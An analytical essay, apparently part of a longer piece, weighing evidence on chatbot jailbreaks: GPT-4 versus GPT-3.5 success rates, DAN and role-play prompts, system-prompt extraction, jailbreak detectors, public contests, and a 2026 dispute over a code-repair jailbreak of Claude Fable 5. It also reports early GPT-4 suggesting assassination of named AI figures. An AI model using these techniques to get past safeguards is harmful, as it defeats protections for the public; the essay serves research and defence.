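Some people who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI were closer to Albert's position. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote on Twitter that red teaming was "incredibly important" but that he was increasingly concerned it was "far from sufficient". In an interview excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023), he also called for tools that use the technology itself to detect fraud and manipulation, and for early access for the people building them. Jailbreakers cannot supply this kind of protection, because a swindler may be able to get a convincing email from a chatbot with an innocent-looking request that the chatbot has no reason to refuse.

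Paul Röttger, another red team member, told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that it was very difficult to predict how people would use these models. Labenz made a similar point to Albert when calling for a far bigger red team. Labenz saw "some real wisdom" in releasing models to understand them, but had doubts about the speed.

Labenz's tests show why the private stage also matters. He told Sherwood News that when he played an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the technology down, the early GPT-4 suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. It was clearly better for a tester to discover that before the release than for the public to do so afterwards. Ovadya's and Labenz's criticisms may not be typical of the testers, however. Most testers Sherwood News spoke to thought OpenAI was taking safety seriously and found its process robust.

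Labenz also suggested to Albert, as a possible fix, that OpenAI might train the model on examples in which it begins a harmful answer, notices that it is doing so and stops. He did not know whether the company had already tried this. He expected it to have side effects and thought jailbreakers would then look for a way to switch the model back.

Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, was one of the few outside researchers to comment on Albert himself. She told Metz that he and people like him belonged to a long tradition of breaking new technology, going back at least to the phone phreaks of the 1950s, who hacked telephone systems by reproducing tones that let them make free calls. She found most of what she saw playful but thought it could become less so. She also considered jailbreaks a kind of early warning about how people would use AI tools in unintended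 ways.

The comparison with phone phreaking also helps to explain why jailbreaks are hard to stop. Phreakers' tones worked because the network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, and telephone companies eventually moved those signals to a separate channel. A language model also receives its rules and the user's words as one stream of text. OpenAI had begun to label the two separately with a format called ChatML, which it hoped would eventually solve prompt injection. In April Albert gave GPT-4 a list of 10 to 15 rules in the part reserved for the developer, then, as an ordinary user, got it to repeat them word for word in about three prompts.

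## What the evidence says about his claims

Later evidence bears on four of Albert's claims: that GPT-4 was harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, that jailbreakers would always find new attacks as developers blocked old ones, that crowds find more attacks than laboratories, and that jailbreaks would matter more as models grew stronger. Most of the studies use prompts and models from 2023 and 2024, so they can show whether he was right at the time, but companies have since replaced those models. The best evidence on the last claim is a dispute from June 2026.

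### Was GPT-4 harder to jailbreak?

Albert tested roughly 70 of his older prompts on GPT-4 and found that only 7 still worked well, which persuaded him that OpenAI's 82% figure was about right. But the two results measure different things. OpenAI's figure, from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), compares how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered forbidden requests, with or without a jailbreak. If GPT-3.5 had answered 50 out of 100 such requests, an 82% reduction would mean that GPT-4 answered 9. OpenAI chose the prompts behind its safety charts itself and described them as "a challenging set". Albert counted jailbreaks, and a prompt passed only if it could get answers to the worst questions. Most of the prompts that failed could still produce swear words and mildly offensive jokes. He also paraphrased OpenAI's figure as a reduction in "adversarial outputs", which made it sound closer to his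 own test than it was. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also said that training GPT-4 on people's attempts to get around its rules did not fully solve jailbreaks.

Albert's test also favoured GPT-4 because his prompts came from Jailbreak Chat, which had collected prompts that beat GPT-3.5. Some of them would have failed on GPT-4 even if OpenAI had not improved its defences at all. Suppose that, of 100 prompts, 20 work on model A and 20 work on model B, but only 5 work on both. The two models are equally easy to break. If a website collects the 20 prompts that beat A and someone tries them on B, only 5 will work, and B will look four times as secure. Starting with the 20 that beat B would make A look better by the same amount.

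Albert's remark to Vice that GPT-4 no longer allowed role-play jailbreaks was too broad. The old role-play prompts had mostly stopped working, but new ones could still work, as his own April prompt showed.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, compared the two models more systematically. They took 78 prompts from Albert's site and wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They put every combination to each model five times, 31,200 queries in all, and checked the answers by hand. By the counts in their results table, the jailbreaks succeeded in 87.2% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4. (Their text gives 87.2% as the GPT-4 rate, which contradicts the table.)

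Both rates are too high, because neither model blocked anything in two of the eight categories, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions. GPT-4 answered those questions even without a jailbreak. Without those two categories, the rates are 82.9% for GPT-3.5 and 66.1% for GPT-4, which is about a fifth lower than GPT-3.5's. The largest improvement was in harmful content, such as encouraging self-harm, where the rate fell from 73% to 45%. GPT-4 was therefore harder to jailbreak, but by much less than OpenAI's or Albert's figure might suggest if read as a general measure of security.

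Albert's stricter standard explains much of the gap between his 7 in 70 and these rates. A prompt that worked on questions about scams but not on questions about weapons would score fairly well in Liu and colleagues' study and fail Albert's test. Liu and colleagues also collected prompts until late April, when people had been writing jailbreaks specifically for GPT-4 for six weeks.

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt tested several of the site's prompts in *Jailbroken* (2023). Albert's role-play prompt AIM got GPT-4 to comply with about three-quarters of 32 harmful requests. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of the time, resisted all the role-play prompts from the site, but other kinds of attack worked on it. Labenz had similarly told Albert on The Cognitive Revolution that he found Claude harder than GPT-4 to break with simple role-play. Training can evidently protect a model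 very well against a familiar type of jailbreak while doing little to stop other types.

None of these success rates shows how useful the answers were. Albert's jailbreak score had the same weakness, since GPT-3.5 marked each answer only as offensive or not. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scale that gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. If a jailbreak gets ten answers, of which eight sound villainous but are useless and two are usable, a yes-or-no test gives it ten out of ten, while this scale would give it little more than two.

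Souly and colleagues found that many jailbreaks did far worse on this scale than earlier studies had reported. They also found that jailbreaks tended to worsen the answers of a model that had not been trained to refuse. Albert blamed OpenAI's fine-tuning for the thin answers he got from GPT-4, but an elaborate prompt about a villain or a piece of code may itself distract the model from the question. Liu and colleagues found that when a prompt disguised a request as a program, the model sometimes explained the code and never got to the forbidden question.

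### A cat-and-mouse game

Albert told VentureBeat in March 2023 that OpenAI was usually slow to patch jailbreaks, but in April he agreed with Labenz that the company had been updating GPT-3.5 about every two weeks. Both statements can be true, because he added that no single update fixed everything, so a typical jailbreak may have survived several updates. Vice's retest was inconclusive, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI responded faster.

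Liu and colleagues offer some support for the slower account. A version of the DAN prompt dated 6 March 2023 succeeded in all 200 of their attempts that spring, while an older one, DAN 5.0, succeeded in only 93. They thought OpenAI had gradually learned to block the older versions. But their table dates both DAN 5.0 and DAN 7.0 to 25 February, and DAN 7.0 succeeded 196 times. Age cannot explain that difference, so DAN 7.0 may have been a better prompt.

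Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made much the same forecast as Albert. He told Metz it would be "sort of a race", with some jailbreaks failing as companies changed their models and people finding new jailbreaks. Kumar was more hopeful. He thought his jailbreak exploited a conflict between OpenAI's training of GPT-4 to help with a coding task and its training of the model to avoid harmful text. He told Vice that "jailbreaks like this would cease" as developers got better at balancing the two.

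To study this race, Piet and colleagues took 76 prompts from 188 archived snapshots of Jailbreak Chat, dating from February to December 2023. They used the site's votes to simulate which jailbreaks people would have been using each day, assuming that novices chose popular prompts and experienced users chose ones gaining votes. They added jailbreaks from other sites and nearly 20,000 ordinary requests, and trained a detector, a separate model meant to spot jailbreaks before they reach the chatbot.

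A detector trained on only the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When retrained every week on its own labels, it missed 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly flagged one ordinary request in a thousand. Retraining worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so most new ones were similar enough to old ones for the detector to recognise them and learn from them.

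This is better news for defenders than Albert's phrase suggests, with two large qualifications. The simulated attackers did not know about the detector and did not try to evade it, so the test left out the attackers' half of the cat-and-mouse game. The detector also did badly with unfamiliar attacks. Against two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak, it caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. A second system, which tested suspicious prompts by pairing them with other forbidden questions, caught 51% and 79%.

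Separate detectors let developers respond faster. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, whereas a company can update a small detector much more often. Albert had called such filters a band-aid. By 2026 they were an important part of Anthropic's defences, and in June the company trained a new one in under three weeks to block a newly reported jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stopped that technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

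The same post called it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. So three years on, Albert and Riedl's forecast had held and Kumar's had not. But jailbreaking had become much harder. Albert had written a universal jailbreak for GPT-4 in ten minutes, while CyberScoop reported that testers inside and outside Anthropic had spent 1,000 hours attacking Claude Fable 5 without finding one.

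### Do crowds find more than laboratories?

In *Do Anything Now* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 accounts had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. The number of accounts is close to the 1,000 people Albert imagined, but it does not show whether those users found more than a laboratory would. Nobody counted what a laboratory found in the same year, and companies publish only some of what their testers discover. The total also counts prompts rather than the "novel methods of attack" in Albert's claim.

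Many of the prompts were variations on a few ideas. Liu and colleagues sorted their 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat into ten patterns and found that 76 relied at least partly on pretending, such as giving the chatbot a role to play. They suggested that people preferred pretending because it was easy, whereas other methods, such as a translation jailbreak, required some knowledge of two languages. Piet and colleagues reviewed the data that Shen and colleagues had gathered and confirmed only around 900 of 2,674 entries as general-purpose jailbreaks. The others included role-plays that worked for a single purpose, forbidden questions with no jailbreak attached and harmless prompts.

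Shen and colleagues also found that 28 accounts had each kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Much of the crowd's value may therefore come from a small number of persistent people. A company could hire them, as Anthropic did with Albert, but it would first need to find them, and a public site is a good way to do that.

Contests offer a better test, because everyone attacks the same system and the organisers can count the successes. Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check both the user's messages and the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week, with eight levels of forbidden questions.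 Four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

This is probably the best evidence for Albert's view, because people in a public contest found something that a large group of invited testers had not. But the two tests are hard to compare, because the prototype had refused far too many harmless requests and Anthropic had loosened the filters before the public contest. Four successes among 339 people also fit the idea that a crowd is mainly useful for finding a few exceptional attackers.

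A larger competition in 2025 tested AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants tried 1.8 million times to make 22 agents break their rules and succeeded more than 60,000 times. A laboratory team could generate that many attempts automatically, though not by hand, and the total is again weak evidence of how many different methods people found.

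Researchers at Amazon, not the public or Anthropic's own testers, found the jailbreak that caused the dispute of June 2026, using a simple change of wording. The public had had little chance to find it first, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the government intervened. Afterwards Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outside researchers could submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic wanted to find major jailbreaks, with its partners, before malicious users did. This is a kind of crowdsourced red teaming, but researchers report their findings to the company instead of posting them for others to build on.

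### Jailbreaks of stronger models

Albert had said jailbreaks were a sign of trouble to come with more powerful models. By 2025, security organisations had begun to handle them somewhat like ordinary software flaws. That April, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes warnings about security vulnerabilities, issued a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One used a fictional scenario inside another, the same basic idea as Albert's UCAR prompt two years earlier. The center rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but warned that people could use them to get help with weapons, drugs, phishing emails and malware. The notice is better evidence that an old type of jailbreak still worked on newer models than that jailbreaks had become dangerous.

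A jailbreak could do more harm with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable's safeguards are meant to keep the public from using those abilities. In 2023, a jailbreak of GPT-4 produced hacking instructions that Albert called terrible, whereas a universal jailbreak of Fable could give an attacker close to expert-level help.

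The Amazon researchers' jailbreak was much narrower. They gave Fable code that contained security flaws, some already public and others planted for the test. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but repaired the code when asked. The model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses, as Kahn noted in *Fix this code* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House about the finding. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

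Katie Moussouris, who had criticised the secrecy rules of OpenAI's 2023 bounty, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had not really bypassed anything. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she called this work the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. She thought nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

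About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in a similar way. According to Luta Security, Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so the letter is better evidence about how much the signers valued the models than about the jailbreak.

Anthropic's account differs from Moussouris's in one important respect. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris described the researchers turning the model's output into scripts that tested the repairs. Both may be describing the same thing, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it is meant to stop. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same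 flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It had an obvious interest in that result, but others can check it fairly easily, and it agrees with what the letter's signatories said about their own work.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained its new filter. The filter undercuts Moussouris's claim that the behaviour could not be fixed, at least for the technique in the report. But it also raises more false alarms, which supports her point that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

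Albert was right that jailbreaks would become more important, but the clearest damage in this case came from the response to one. Every user lost access to Fable for almost three weeks because of a narrow jailbreak that exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The response is also an unreliable measure of the danger, because the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic. An unnamed source told Axios, in remarks that Kahn repeated, that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that hiring her to review the report may have made matters worse.

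Anthropic concluded that the industry needed an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone can get hold of it. Albert's jailbreak score covered only part of the second. His best GPT-4 prompts would have rated highly on the last three, since they worked on almost any question, anyone could paste them in, and he had put them on a public website. They would have rated low on the first, because an attacker could learn little from GPT-4 that they couldn't find with a search engine.
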